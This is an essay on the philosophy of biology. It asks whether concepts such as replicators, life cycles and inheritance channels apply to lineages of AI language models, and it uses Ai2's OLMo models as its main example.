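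With the weights themselves, everything depends on how the laboratory makes B. In continued training, B begins with an exact copy, including any change that someone made to A's weights. Training then alters the copy, which has no close parallel in genes, since an animal's DNA stays nearly the same throughout its life. A deliberately simple case shows how much of a change can survive. Suppose a single weight α has a best value α* for the new data, and that the cost is

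C = ½h(α − α*)²

where h measures how strongly the new data constrain the weight. Now train two copies of B, one with the change and one without, using the gradient descent rule with learning rate γ. If their weights differ by d₀ at the start, then after n steps they differ by

dₙ = (1 − γh)ⁿ · d₀

After a thousand steps, less than 0.01 percent of the original difference remains when γh is 0.01, but about 90 percent remains when γh is 0.0001. The formula is only a guide, because the weights of a real network affect one another and the constraints change during training. Still, it shows how further training can erase one inherited change and leave another almost intact. The changes that remain are likely to be ones that make little difference on the new data, although they may matter a great deal in other situations.

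If model B trains from scratch, altering model A's finished weights affects B only if B learns from A's outputs. In distillation, B does learn from them, so an alteration that changes A's answers may also change B's.

Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case in birds. A young bird hears a song, stores it in its nervous system, and later sings it to others. A mistake at either stage can reach the next generation, so the song is a good candidate for a replicator despite having two quite different physical forms, though it is a less clear candidate than a gene. In distillation, a pattern of behaviour passes from model A's weights into text or probabilities and then into model B's weights. By the definition, B's behaviour is then partly a replicate of A's, but B's weights are not a replicate of A's weights.

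Developers also sometimes make a model by averaging the weights of two others. The new model is not a replicate of either one, because neither alone accounts for its overall resemblance to them. Godfrey-Smith makes the same argument about children and their parents.

Chips, power and public text mostly fail the test because they persist instead of leaving copies. A faulty chip might disturb the training of both A and B, but it would be the same chip both times, not a copy. Persisting and being copied are harder to distinguish for computer files, since two runs may read the same tokenizer file from one disk, yet each copies it into memory to use it. A checkpoint passes the test only for later stages of its own run, unless the laboratory starts another model from it.

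The test also bears on how large a replicator can be. In sexual species, chromosomes exchange segments when eggs and sperm form. This soon breaks up long stretches of DNA, but short ones can last for many generations, which is why Dawkins settled on genes instead of whole genomes. Engineers similarly revise a training recipe piece by piece. After several generations, nobody may be using the original recipe, but some of its settings and functions may be unchanged. These parts are better candidates for replicators than the whole recipe.

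### The extended replicator

In 1996 Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison proposed keeping the concept of a replicator but dropping the assumption that only genes qualify. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their account, a replicator is a developmental resource adapted for transmitting similarity between generations. It must come from a process whose biological function is to produce copies that work as the original did. Genes meet this condition, and so may learned songs, burrows that successive generations reuse, and microbes living in a host. The three meant their proposal to be narrower than developmental systems theory, separating a limited set of replicators from the many other things that happen to recur.

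Griffiths and Gray replied in 1997 that the criterion excludes nothing they had wanted to include. They had counted a resource as part of the developmental system only if its role in the life cycle has an evolutionary explanation, and they argued that all such resources are extended replicators by Sterelny, Smith and Dickison's own definition. A defender of their view can argue that even sunlight qualifies, though no lineage made it, because selection has shaped how a seedling reaches the light and this relationship between plant and sun recurs in every generation.

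If Griffiths and Gray are right, the dispute is less about what organisms inherit than about whether to describe it as many replicators or as one system. Griesemer, a philosopher of biology, describes the developmental systems view as a "causal democracy" of equally necessary resources and thinks Sterelny and colleagues stopped halfway towards it.

Godfrey-Smith objects instead that the criterion excludes too much. Copying must sometimes have happened haphazardly before mechanisms for it evolved, and evolutionary theory has to explain how those mechanisms arose. If evolution required replicators, and replicators required a history of selection, neither could have begun.

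The two definitions give different results for some AI resources. Suppose model A overuses a word, its text spreads across the web, and model B picks up the habit because its developers accidentally include that text in its training data. This transmission satisfies Godfrey-Smith's definition, because a different habit in A would have passed to B in the same way. It fails the functional criterion, because nobody chose or maintained the web as a means of passing habits between models. When a laboratory deliberately uses A as a teacher, the transmission satisfies both definitions, provided that the laboratory's choice of methods counts as selection.

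The functional criterion is useful for working out what a laboratory's procedures are for, but it is a poor guide to which unwanted traits may pass to a successor, because an accidental route can transmit a trait as effectively as an intended one. The altered-copy test is a better guide to those traits.

### Selection without replicators

Sterelny avoids the circle by accepting that evolution, at least in its early stages, can proceed without replicators. Godfrey-Smith goes further and argues that natural selection never strictly requires them. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: the members of a population vary, the variation affects how many offspring they have, and offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. The resemblance can be loose, and any mechanism can produce it.

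Selection can change a population even when the typical offspring is not a copy of its parent. In an asexual population where half the members have size 10 and half have size 20, the average size is 15. If each parent's offspring are, on average, halfway between the parent's size and 15, and only the larger members reproduce, the next generation's average size is 17.5. Biologists measure this resemblance by heritability, the slope of a line relating offspring to parents, which is 0.5 here. Perfect copying would give a slope of 1 if the environment did not vary.

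Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave also argue that Darwinian evolution can occur without replicators, with particular attention to its earliest stages. Godfrey-Smith still accepts that DNA is the main way living things on Earth transmit variation, and he suspects that inheritance without any replicators could play only a limited role in worlds like ours.

He expects replicators to become hard to identify when many factors contribute to a resemblance and a change could enter at many points. Much of human culture is like this. He suggests that true replicators in culture may be rare or limited to theoretically unimportant cases such as photocopying. AI laboratories are unusual cultural settings in this respect, because much of what they hand down is files that a computer can copy exactly.

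Engineers' working habits, like other parts of culture, may have several sources. An engineer may distrust a certain kind of data because of a failed experiment, a colleague's advice and a published paper. If the next model's engineers share that distrust, their attitude may not be a copy of any single earlier thing, but it could still make their model resemble its predecessor.

### What follows for each way of making a successor

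The claim that AI lineages have no single privileged replicator is only partly right for continued training. The weights are not the only replicator, because a tokenizer, a filter and a training program can also transmit alterations. But the weights can transmit abilities, habits and the effects of old bugs that nobody has identified, even after the data or code that caused them is gone, and no other resource in continued training does this so generally. Someone who agrees with Dawkins could reasonably call that a privilege, though a weaker one than genes have, because further training may overwrite what the weights transmit.

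The claim is much stronger when B trains from scratch, because no other resource then plays the role that A's weights play in continued training. If the laboratory reuses A's code and data, an altered setting carries over in the code and an altered document carries over in the data, and neither file can replace the other.

This supports developmental systems theory over the view that there is a single hereditary material, but it does not support treating everything B needs as one indivisible inheritance. A laboratory can often replace the tokenizer while keeping the data, or correct the data while keeping the code. Mameli's pluralism fits this better than holism does. It also allows for resemblances that come from shared habits or persistent resources without a replicator. A laboratory can still select among models trained from scratch, as long as its better models tend to have better successors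 than its worse ones.

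## The training life cycle as the unit that evolves

The altered-copy test follows single items, such as a tokenizer or a line of code, from one model to the next. Griffiths and Gray use a larger unit of evolution, the life cycle. In AI, this would be something like a round of development, from preparing the data to planning the next model. Population models of AI usually treat whole trained models as the units instead. Whether a round of development qualifies depends on what counts as a life cycle.

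### What makes a series of events a life cycle

Griffiths and Gray's definition of 1994 sets three conditions:

- *Repetition:* a life cycle is a series of developmental events that repeats as a unit in a lineage.
- *Rebuilding:* each cycle opens with a period in which the functional structures typical of the lineage have to form again from relatively simple resources.
- *Heritable variation:* at that point, a difference in the resources must be able to change the cycle in a way that reappears in later cycles.

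A human life meets all three. A fertilized egg has no heart or hands, so these must form again. A mutation in the egg can affect the person who grows from it and that person's grandchildren.

The best-known problem case for the definition is Elvis Presley. Sterelny asked whether Presley belongs to the developmental system of everyone whose musical taste he shaped. If every influence counts, developmental systems have no boundaries and no two people have the same one. Griffiths and Gray exclude Presley by requiring an evolutionary explanation. They contrasted a person's thumbs with a scar on the hand. Both have causes in that person's development, but only the thumbs are there because of what happened in earlier generations. Similarly, humans may have evolved a capacity to pick up the music of their group, but Presley's role in shaping their taste did not evolve.

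The same requirement can sort the influences on an AI model. A strange web page that leaves a trace in only one model is like the scar. A kind of data that a laboratory keeps using because earlier models did well with it is more like the thumb. The requirement is hard for outsiders to apply because they rarely know why a laboratory kept something.

Resources also recur at different rates. Cells divide many times within one life, while a termite mound can outlast many termites. The rebuilding condition rules out both as measures of the cycle's length, because a cell division does not rebuild the body and a mound can serve through many rebuildings. For the same reason, a step of gradient descent is not a life cycle, although training repeats it many times. A cycle is also shorter than the lifespan of a laboratory's training software. Software such as Olmo-core 3, the redesigned version that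 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) introduced in October 2026, can serve many models before anyone replaces it.

Aphids raise a similar problem. Through the summer, successive generations of females bear daughters without mating, and in autumn a sexual generation produces eggs that survive the winter. The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that all the aphids descended from one egg are a single evolutionary individual. By Griffiths and Gray's conditions, each aphid seems to have its own life cycle, since she grows from one cell and a mutation in that cell can pass to her daughters. But the yearly cycle from egg to egg also repeats and starts from something simple. The theory can accept both answers. Griffiths and Stotz explain in *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory* that Griffiths and Gray expected life cycles to be nested at several levels of organization.

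Metamorphosis shows why the definition needs its condition about heritable variation. Inside a fly's pupa, much of the larva's body breaks down and the adult grows largely from small clusters of cells. Although this resembles rebuilding from simple resources, the fly's offspring don't inherit a mutation in the cells that form a wing, because its eggs or sperm come from other cells. Metamorphosis is therefore a stage of one life cycle rather than the start of a new one.

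### One round of the OLMo family

Few laboratories publish enough for an outsider to follow a whole round of development, but Ai2 does for its OLMo language models. It releases the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a team member. Ai2's November 2025 announcement, also titled *Olmo 3*, calls this whole record the "model flow".

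The round that produced Olmo 3 began with preparing its data. The engineers gave more weight to text about science, technology and mathematics than they had for the previous generation, OLMo 2. They then trained the base model in three stages: pretraining, midtraining (a shorter stage on selected data) and long-context extension, which prepares the model to handle long documents. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives scores on groups of maths and coding tests after each stage. The scores below are for models with about 7 billion weights.

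| Model and stage just completed | Tokens so far, in trillions | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, pretraining | 4 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 5.9 | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 6 | 59.8 | 31.9 |
| Olmo 3, long-context extension | 6.05 | 54.4 | 30.6 |

Post-training came next. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study that uses the published checkpoints, lists them in order. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 starts as a base model, learns to imitate good answers, then trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally becomes the finished assistant. The study lists the same steps in the same order for the OLMo 2 model of the same size, so the sequence repeats at least across these two generations.

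Test results from one round can help a laboratory plan the next. *Olmo 3* compares the new models with OLMo 2 and attributes their gains in science, maths and coding largely to the extra weight on technical data, which gave planners a reason to keep the data mixture. In March 2026, Ai2 (2026) reported on Olmo Hybrid, a model that combines the usual transformer design with a different kind of layer. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, it matched Olmo 3's accuracy after training on 49 percent fewer tokens. This result gave planners a reason to change the architecture.

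The best starting point for the cycle is when a new network has only random weights. Its abilities have yet to form, and a change to the data or settings at that point can carry over to later cycles. Data preparation comes earlier and belongs to the end of the previous cycle, as provision for the next, much as the male brush turkey builds an incubation mound before there are eggs to put in it. One repetition of the cycle ends when the successor's network begins training, but the older model can remain in use, as a parent can live on after its offspring hatch. *Answering in the User's Variety*, for example, used OLMo 2 checkpoints downloaded in the autumn of 2026, some ten months after Olmo 3 came out.

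### Stages, branches and new cycles

On this reading, a new cycle begins when a laboratory trains a successor from scratch with a recipe handed down from the previous model. A checkpoint is a stage within a cycle, however much the model has just changed, in the same way that caterpillars and butterflies are stages of one life cycle. Olmo 3's midtraining used only about 0.1 trillion tokens, less than 2 percent of what the model had seen by then, but it raised the maths score by 36 points, more than three times the gap between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 after pretraining.

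But midtraining and metamorphosis are stages for different reasons. A change that first arises in a fly's wing cells cannot reach the fly's offspring, whereas an engineer who changes the midtraining data can write that change into the recipe for the next model. Heritable variation can therefore enter at any point in the training sequence, so the variation condition cannot separate stages from new cycles in AI, and only the rebuilding condition can. Midtraining fails the rebuilding condition because it starts with a network that already works.

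Version numbers do not follow the boundaries between life cycles. VentureBeat describes Olmo 3.1 as the product of longer reinforcement learning. Where that means continuing an existing model's training, the result is a later stage of the same cycle under a new name. Another model in the release, the 32-billion-weight assistant Olmo 3.1 Instruct, starts from the saved Olmo 3 base and goes through its own post-training. It is a branch, like an identical twin that separates from an embryo after development has begun. Ai2 called it a "sibling" of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 assistant, though the two do not share a base model.

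A single recipe can also produce siblings. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents a suite of five Ai2 base models, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, all produced by one consistent recipe. If each began with its own random weights, the five models are parallel life cycles rather than successive generations. Bolmo is closer to metamorphosis, since Ai2 made it by retrofitting existing language models to read bytes, the basic units of a computer file, instead of tokens. The change is drastic, but the retrofit starts from a network that already has most of its abilities.

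Fine-tuned models are the hardest to classify. *Answering in the User's Variety* traces Hugging Face's assistant Zephyr-7B-β to a base model from Mistral. As part of Mistral's lineage, Zephyr is a late stage on a side branch, because it inherited its ability to use language from the base model. Ai2's Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 are post-training projects that began with base models from Meta, but each time the team had to produce the behaviour of a helpful assistant again in a network that lacked it. If that behaviour is the typical trait of the Tülu lineage, each Tülu model completes its own cycle.

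The "relatively simple resource" condition makes most sense if it applies only to the structures a lineage has to rebuild, not to everything it uses. A cuckoo's egg, for example, develops with the help of an adult bird far more complex than the egg. On this reading, a fine-tune can be a stage in one lineage and a new cycle in another, even though its base model is complex. A single fine-tune that nobody follows up is only a stage, because nothing repeats.

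If a laboratory kept one network for ten years and released a new model each year by continued training, all ten models could be stages of one unfinished cycle under the definition's rebuilding condition, even if the last had almost nothing in common with the first. A researcher studying selection among such models would have to drop the condition or treat each release as a new cycle because it rebuilds some narrower set of behaviours, as a Tülu model does. The definition works much better for series that regularly restart from random weights.

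### Who restarts the cycle?

One objection is that a training pipeline does not restart itself, whereas a fertilized egg develops without anyone deciding that it should. When Ai2 finished Olmo 3, people began work on a successor, and they could have stopped. Nothing in the weights or the code started that work. On this objection, a series of models resembles the nests that one bird builds year after year, which look alike because the same bird built them, not because one nest produced the next.

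The objection cannot rest on dependence alone. Hermit crabs live in shells that snails made, and cuckoos leave other birds to raise their young, yet both have life cycles. Each generation repeats its relationship to the resource, as with the seedling and the sun. Griffiths and Stotz point out that evolution can favour one such relationship over another. Some parasitic insects and birds imprint on a host and seek out the same kind when they breed, and two populations with the same imprinting mechanism can differ in success because one has a better host. The Tülu projects depend on base models in a similar way. A team that applies the same post-training recipe to a stronger base will probably get a better assistant.

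However, models do less to bring about the next cycle than crabs, which find their shells, or cuckoos, which lay their eggs. Griffiths and Gray require each cycle to be "initiated as a causal consequence of one or more previous cycles", and AI models meet this requirement to different degrees. Continued training and distillation clearly meet it, but a model trained from scratch without its predecessor's outputs may draw on little more from that predecessor than some test results. OLMo 2's modest maths scores may have encouraged Ai2 to use more technical data, but rival models' scores could have had the same effect. The finished OLMo 2 may therefore have contributed little to Olmo 3, while the earlier round of work, including the code and the engineers' experience, probably contributed a lot.

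The evolving cycle must therefore include the work of the people who restart it. This concedes much to the objection, but it does not follow that the laboratory is what evolves. A laboratory's staff, offices and money mostly persist, so it does not rebuild itself from simple resources each time it trains a model. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) notes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. The round of development that the laboratory carries out does repeat, rebuild and vary. Because Ai2 publishes its data and code, another group with enough computers could carry out the next round, although some laboratory would still have to do it.

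Griffiths and Gray's 2001 account of an individual supports this separation. They described an individual as a life cycle whose parts cannot rebuild themselves once cut off from the whole. Olmo 3's weights cannot rebuild themselves anywhere. Its engineers can leave and start a different project, so they are more like hosts than organs of the cycle, although they also choose and redesign what they host.

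### Does a model family persist through retraining?

On Griffiths and Stotz's account, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 can be connected by more than a name even if no weights pass from the first to the second. Griffiths and Stotz treat processes as more basic than the things that take part in them, and the process determines which things belong to the system. Their example is Celia Moore's research on young rats. A mother rat licks her male pups more than her female ones because the males' urine is different, and this licking contributes to male sexual development. The difference in urine is itself a result of earlier sexual development. Listing licking as part of the environment would miss the fact that the pup's own development helps to bring it about.

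They explain identity over time in the same way. A caterpillar and a butterfly are the same individual because one developed from the other, not because they look alike. Philosophers call this *genidentity*. A model family is a lineage of many cycles rather than one individual, but a similar principle applies. The family persists as long as each round begins as a consequence of earlier rounds and uses what they passed on. It can therefore survive when every weight is new, and even when the architecture changes, as in Olmo Hybrid. Resemblance is not enough, since shared training text can also produce it, and neither is a shared name. If Ai2 sold the name "Olmo" to a company with its own data, code and staff, that company's first Olmo would begin a different lineage.

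Events can also differ from one cycle to the next. Some newts become land-living adults, while others of the same species keep their larval form and breed in water. Griffiths and Stotz count both as cycles of one lineage because the newts share a strategy for responding to different conditions. A laboratory that gives small and large models somewhat different post-training might have a similarly flexible strategy.

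Their test for where one individual ends and another begins comes from life-history theory, the study of how organisms divide limited resources among growth, survival and reproduction. Stages belong to one life if they trade off against one another. It can make evolutionary sense for a person to accept a higher risk of cancer in old age in return for having more children, but the same risk would not make sense if someone else had the children instead. Olmo 3 has a trade-off that fits this test. Long-context extension lowered the smaller model's maths score from 59.8 to 54.4, which makes sense only if the same model gains something in return.

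Yet laboratories also make trade-offs between one model and the next. A laboratory might cut short one model's reinforcement learning to free chips for a successor if the successor would gain more than the older model lost. Parents also make sacrifices for their offspring, but a laboratory can plan several models under one budget as a single project. This test therefore blurs the boundary between rounds, and the strategy that unites them is the laboratory's. Griffiths and Gray's rebuilding condition is more useful for AI because it draws a clearer line, at the return to random weights.

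### AI as part of the human life cycle

Rainey asks the reverse question, whether AI could become something that humans inherit. The question draws on the study of major evolutionary transitions, in which formerly separate units become parts of a new individual and reproduce as part of it. For example, ancient microbes combined to form the complex cell. Rainey calls a transition *autogenic* if the new part comes from within the lineage that later absorbs it. Most things that lineages produce, such as duplicated genes, tools and language, change evolution without creating a new kind of individual. Transmissible cancers, which start as an animal's own cells and spread to other animals, show that something from inside a body can become a separate evolving lineage.

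The paper considers three ways in which AI might take part in such a transition. Centralized AI systems could change human evolution without reproducing themselves. Self-copying AI systems could evolve separately and then form partnerships with people. Or AI could become part of human development, handed on from parents to children. In Rainey's example of this third way, a society gives each child an AI system derived from the ones the child's parents used. This depends on the rule of transmission rather than the device, so AI would not have to enter the body or the genes. Selection could then act on differences between human–AI pairs.

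Rainey places present-day language models in the centralized group and describes them as showing "persistence without descent". On this view, retraining modifies something that continues to exist and keeps the improvements it acquires, which Rainey compares to Lamarckian inheritance. The description fits an online assistant whose owner replaces the model behind it every few months. It fits OLMo less well, because OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are separate models, available at the same time, and the later one had to learn its abilities starting from random weights. Rainey could reply that a new model is not yet an offspring. That reply is partly convincing for a model trained from scratch, because the older model itself may contribute little to it.

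In developmental systems theory, an AI system could become one of the resources that humans inherit, as schools and writing have, without forming a new individual with them. For a new individual to exist, Rainey also requires the combination of human and AI to vary, reproduce and pass on its differences. Current systems hardly meet this standard. Rainey notes that parents already pass on devices, subscriptions and settings, but counts this as cultural transmission for now. When millions of families use the same model, that model cannot account for inherited differences between them.

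Businesses might change sooner. If a company stored its routines and its methods for training and decision-making in an AI system, someone could copy the system into a new setting and recruit people to work with it. The new company would resemble the old one in ways that it could pass on again. Selection among such companies might favour employees who comply with the system's routines. Rainey warns that humans would not necessarily control the resulting individual just because they made the AI. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, descend from organisms that once lived independently, but they have lost most of their genes and come under the control of the nucleus.

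## Four channels of inheritance compared with AI model families

Griffiths and Gray treat everything that rebuilds a life cycle as one inheritance. Some biologists agree that organisms inherit more than genes but keep the kinds of inheritance separate to compare how each works. Jablonka and Lamb (2007) present an influential scheme of this sort in *Précis of Evolution in Four Dimensions*, distinguishing genetic, epigenetic, behavioural and symbolic inheritance.

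### The four kinds in organisms

Sickle cell disease is an example of *genetic* inheritance. A change to one letter of DNA alters one amino acid in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and can cause severe anaemia. Some Bedouin Arabs with the disease have fairly mild symptoms because they carry an unusual variant of a different gene, so the effect of the mutation depends on the rest of the system.

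*Epigenetic* inheritance passes on differences that do not come from differences in DNA sequence. Some mice inherit a yellow coat, obesity and a tendency to develop cancer. The strength of these traits correlates with the amount of methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, at one sequence. Changing a mother's diet during pregnancy can change both the methylation and the traits of her young.

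*Behavioural* inheritance works through social learning. In parts of England, tits learned to open milk bottles, and the habit spread quickly. Inexperienced birds seem to have learned from experienced ones that bottles contain food, and then worked out for themselves how to reach it.

*Symbolic* inheritance uses signs that refer both to things in the world and to one another, under shared rules. Northern peoples, for example, have myths that reflect the benefits of drinking milk, and Jablonka and Lamb suppose that these encouraged the habit. Milk drinking favoured people with a gene variant that lets adults digest milk sugar, so a symbolic tradition can affect genetic evolution.

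These systems store and transmit variation in different ways. Cells have dedicated machinery that copies DNA whatever its sequence, but none that copies a metabolic loop, a set of chemical reactions that keeps itself going. The loop continues in the daughter cells because each receives some of the loop's ingredients when the parent cell divides. The letters of DNA can also change one at a time, whereas a loop varies only as a whole.

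Inheritance systems differ in how much variety they can transmit. According to Protevi's outline of the 2005 book *Evolution in Four Dimensions*, a single isolated loop has two states, on and off. Ten independent loops would therefore allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Ten DNA letters, each of four kinds, allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, and DNA can also grow longer, which is why biologists call its variety unlimited.

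Some inheritance systems can pass on a variation that the parent never shows. A person can pass a gene variant to a child without showing any sign of it, but other birds cannot learn to open milk bottles from a tit that never opens one.

Systems also differ in whether new variation is blind. Jablonka and Lamb distinguish three senses in which a mutation can be "random": the same change does not tend to occur in many individuals, particular conditions do not cause it, and it does not tend to benefit its carrier. New behaviour is usually not blind, because an animal tries things out before others learn from it.

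The table gives the typical case for each system, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Protevi. Methylation is an exception to much of the epigenetic column, because cells copy it with dedicated machinery and each mark can vary independently.

| Property | Genetic | Epigenetic | Behavioural | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Dedicated machinery | Mostly a by-product of ordinary cell activity | Learners reconstruct it, though imitation may have its own machinery | Learners reconstruct it, guided by meaning |
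| Parts vary separately | Yes | Usually not | Only in imitation | Yes |
| Variety | Unlimited | Usually limited | Usually limited | Unlimited |
| Passes on unexpressed | Yes | Usually not | No | Yes |
| New variation | Mostly blind | Often a response to conditions | Shaped by learning | Shaped by learning and planning |

### Weights as genes

Jablonka and Lamb's scheme concerns living things, but people who informally compare AI with biology have identified at least two different things as a model's genes. In one mapping, the genes are the model's weights, and the epigenetic channel could be the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. These instructions change how the model behaves without changing its weights, as methylation can silence a gene without changing its sequence.

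Weights resemble genes when a new model is made by continuing to train an existing one. A computer copies the weights exactly, whatever they contain. Each weight is a separate number, and billions of them allow practically unlimited variety. A behavior that appears only in response to rare prompts passes to the next model with everything else, even if nobody has ever seen it.

The comparison between weights and genes fails when a laboratory trains a successor model from scratch, because the successor inherits none of the old weights, whereas animal offspring always inherit genes from their parents.

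The analogy with genes also fails because fine-tuning, unlike mutation, is not blind. Fine-tuning is non-random in all three senses, since it changes weights in response to particular data, changes two identical copies in much the same way if they receive the same data, and lowers the training loss. Any model built from the fine-tuned checkpoint starts with these changes. The nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann argued that changes in an animal's body cannot reach the cells that produce its eggs or sperm. Continued training has no such barrier, because the weights that run one model are also the starting point of the next. In some population models of AI, inheritance is therefore Lamarckian, meaning that offspring inherit what their parents acquired.

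Standing instructions are a poor match for epigenetic marks. They are text, so a developer can copy them exactly, edit a single sentence, add as many as the model can handle, and keep an instruction for a situation that never arises. In these respects they are more like DNA than like a metabolic loop.

### Training code as genes

The other mapping treats the training code as the genes, its settings as epigenetic marks, and the weights as the body that grows. This mapping suits training from scratch, where a laboratory keeps its code while each model develops new weights.

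Settings could reasonably be called epigenetic. In 1958 the biologist David Nanney compared the genetic system to a library of specifications and proposed that epigenetic systems determine which ones a cell uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected epigenetic systems to be less stable than genes, more open to outside influence, and limited to a small number of states. Settings have the first two characteristics. Engineers change a learning rate more readily than they rewrite the procedure that uses it, often in response to the previous run.

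But settings pass from one model to the next in the same way as code. Engineers often keep them in a text file beside the code, under the same version control. They can change one setting without changing the others, and they can pass on a setting for a feature that is switched off. If an engineer moves a number from the settings file into the code, the mapping implies that it has moved from the epigenetic channel to the genetic one, even though it is still passed on in the same way.

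Continued training fits this mapping awkwardly because the "body" founds the next generation. Plants are a partial parallel. Jablonka and Lamb point out that a plant's reproductive cells repeatedly come from its body cells, which is why gardeners can grow new plants from cuttings. They think this may also help explain why so many of the best examples of epigenetic inheritance between generations come from plants. But a cutting contains the plant's whole genome, whereas a checkpoint contains none of the code that trained it, so someone can download and fine-tune a published model without inheriting its "genes".

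Engineers plan most changes to code, so its variation is no more blind than that of weights. The nearest thing to a random mutation is an unnoticed bug. Code has most of the properties of the symbolic channel because people write it in a formal language and read it. The main difference is that a computer can copy and run code without understanding what it is for.

### Distillation and written documents

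Distillation belongs in the behavioural channel under either mapping. The student has to develop its own way of producing the teacher's answers, just as a young tit has to work out for itself how to open a milk bottle. The teacher need not be a parent. A laboratory can train a student on the outputs of a rival's model, and animals can learn from unrelated members of their group or from other species.

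When the student learns from text, the teacher generally has to display a behaviour to pass it on, although experiments have found that some traits pass through generated data that seems unrelated to them. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities also learns about answers the teacher is unlikely to give, whereas a bird watching another bird gets no comparable information.

Research papers, documentation and specifications of a model's character fit the symbolic channel best. A character specification describes how a laboratory wants a model to behave. Its writers can revise one sentence without changing the rest, and a sentence that nobody acts on this year may influence a model later. Papers also spread ideas between laboratories that share no code or weights, while documentation mostly spreads them among engineers working on the same code.

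These documents can reach a model in two ways, however. Engineers and human raters interpret a specification and act on it, for instance by choosing different training examples. A laboratory can also put the document itself into the training data, where the network learns to predict its words. In Jablonka and Lamb's definition, something becomes information when a receiver can respond functionally to its form and to variations in that form. One document can therefore carry different information to people and to a network. If a laboratory replaced an English specification with an accurate French translation, engineers who read both languages would do the same work as before. But a network trained on the translation would learn to predict different words, and might apply the advice more reliably in French than in English.

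### How well each match fits

The next table compares each proposed match with the typical biological case. "Fits" means the AI resource has the property expected of that channel. For example, a resource that computers copy exactly does not fit the epigenetic channel on copying. The judgements are rough, and those for weights assume continued training.

| Proposed match | Copying | Separate parts | Variety | Unexpressed | New variation | Where it breaks |
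|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as genes | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fails | Training from scratch discards them; fine-tuning passes on acquired changes |
| Standing instructions as epigenetic marks | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fits | Developers can copy them exactly and edit them line by line |
| Code as genes | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fails | A fine-tuner can inherit weights without it |
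| Settings as epigenetic marks | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fits | They pass on just as code does |
| Distillation as behavioural | Fits | Partly | Fails | Partly | Fits | Probabilities reveal answers the teacher rarely gives |
| Documents as symbolic, with engineers as readers | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Works only while people read and follow them |
| Documents as symbolic, when used as training text | Partly | Fits | Fits | Fits | Partly | Wording and repetition matter as well as meaning |

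The properties give no reason to prefer one mapping to the other, because the two differ only in the first four rows and fit equally well there. Weights and code look equally like genes because both are computer files. The supposed epigenetic marks are files too, so they don't resemble real epigenetic marks.

If weights count as the genes in continued training and code counts as the genes in training from scratch, a lineage can change its genetic material between releases. A laboratory might train one model from scratch, produce the next two releases by continued training, and then train another from scratch, which would change the genetic material twice. Animals and plants do not do this, so a biologist who relied on the comparison would have the wrong expectations for the next release.

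### Separate channels or one system?

Jablonka and Lamb agree with developmental systems theory that DNA is a "crucial, but not exclusive" resource. The two sides disagree about whether to divide the other resources into channels. Griffiths and Gray refused to do so partly because resources depend on one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also argued that the information in different channels is not statistically independent and that resources that simply persist are hard to represent as channels. Griesemer and colleagues replied in 2005 that channels can be physically, chemically or biologically distinct even when the information they carry is not independent.

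Both points hold for AI. A learning rate that works well with one dataset may make training unstable with another, so the theory is right that nobody can say in general what each contributes to the finished model. But an engineer can give a colleague the learning rate without the dataset, so Griesemer and colleagues are also right that the two can be passed on separately.

Distinct channels can still interact. Jablonka and Lamb note that a mutation from one DNA letter to another can remove a place where methylation might have occurred. Similarly, if an engineer deletes a function from the training code, a setting that controlled only that function can still pass to the next model in the settings file, but it no longer has any effect.

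The four-way scheme works less well for things that persist. Jablonka and Lamb discuss beavers, whose descendants inherit and maintain a dam along with the surroundings it creates. A laboratory's data centre is rather like the dam, since the laboratory may build it for one model and use it for several more. But the dam has no obvious place among the four systems. The closing list of heritable variation in the *Précis* includes genes, epigenetic variations, behaviour and symbols, and adds what a mother transmits during early development and the surroundings that earlier generations construct.

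### Why four?

Jablonka and Lamb also had difficulty separating behavioural from epigenetic inheritance. Young rabbits learn their mother's food preferences partly from substances that reach them in the womb, through her milk or when they eat her faeces. The 2005 book classes this as behavioural inheritance because it usually results from how parents behave. The *Précis* groups it with epigenetic inheritance because material substances carry the information. Jablonka and Lamb say neither classification is entirely satisfactory.

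Thirteen commentaries appeared with the *Précis*, and several disputed the number of channels. Zen Faulkes and Anita Davelos Baines preferred two groups, one based on cells and the other on brains, and thought that a common framework for both would obscure more than it revealed. They wrote that a jet plane and a tricycle are both forms of transport, but only one requires knowledge of aerodynamics. Jablonka and Lamb answered that epigenetic variants arise and spread too differently from genetic ones to be grouped with them as "cellular", and that behavioural and symbolic inheritance also differ from each other.

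Susan Lappan and Jae Chun Choe asked whether anyone can transmit complex symbolic information without some kind of behaviour. If not, symbolic inheritance may be a special case of behavioural inheritance. The reply was that people can use the same behaviour to transmit different symbolic information, just as identical DNA sequences can carry different epigenetic marks. This is a good answer for speech, since speaking can convey any number of messages. It also helps with distillation, where the same procedure can transmit a polite tone or a method of proof.

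Liane Gabora disputed the claim that behaviour, unlike symbols, cannot skip a generation. In Gabora's example, Ann pats a cat. Bob sees this, but he is holding a baby, so he nuzzles the cat with his foot. Cindy, who saw only Bob, then pats the cat. Patting has skipped a generation without anyone using a symbol. The example weakens the contrast between behaviour and symbols but does not remove it, because Bob still had to do something similar for Cindy to learn from.

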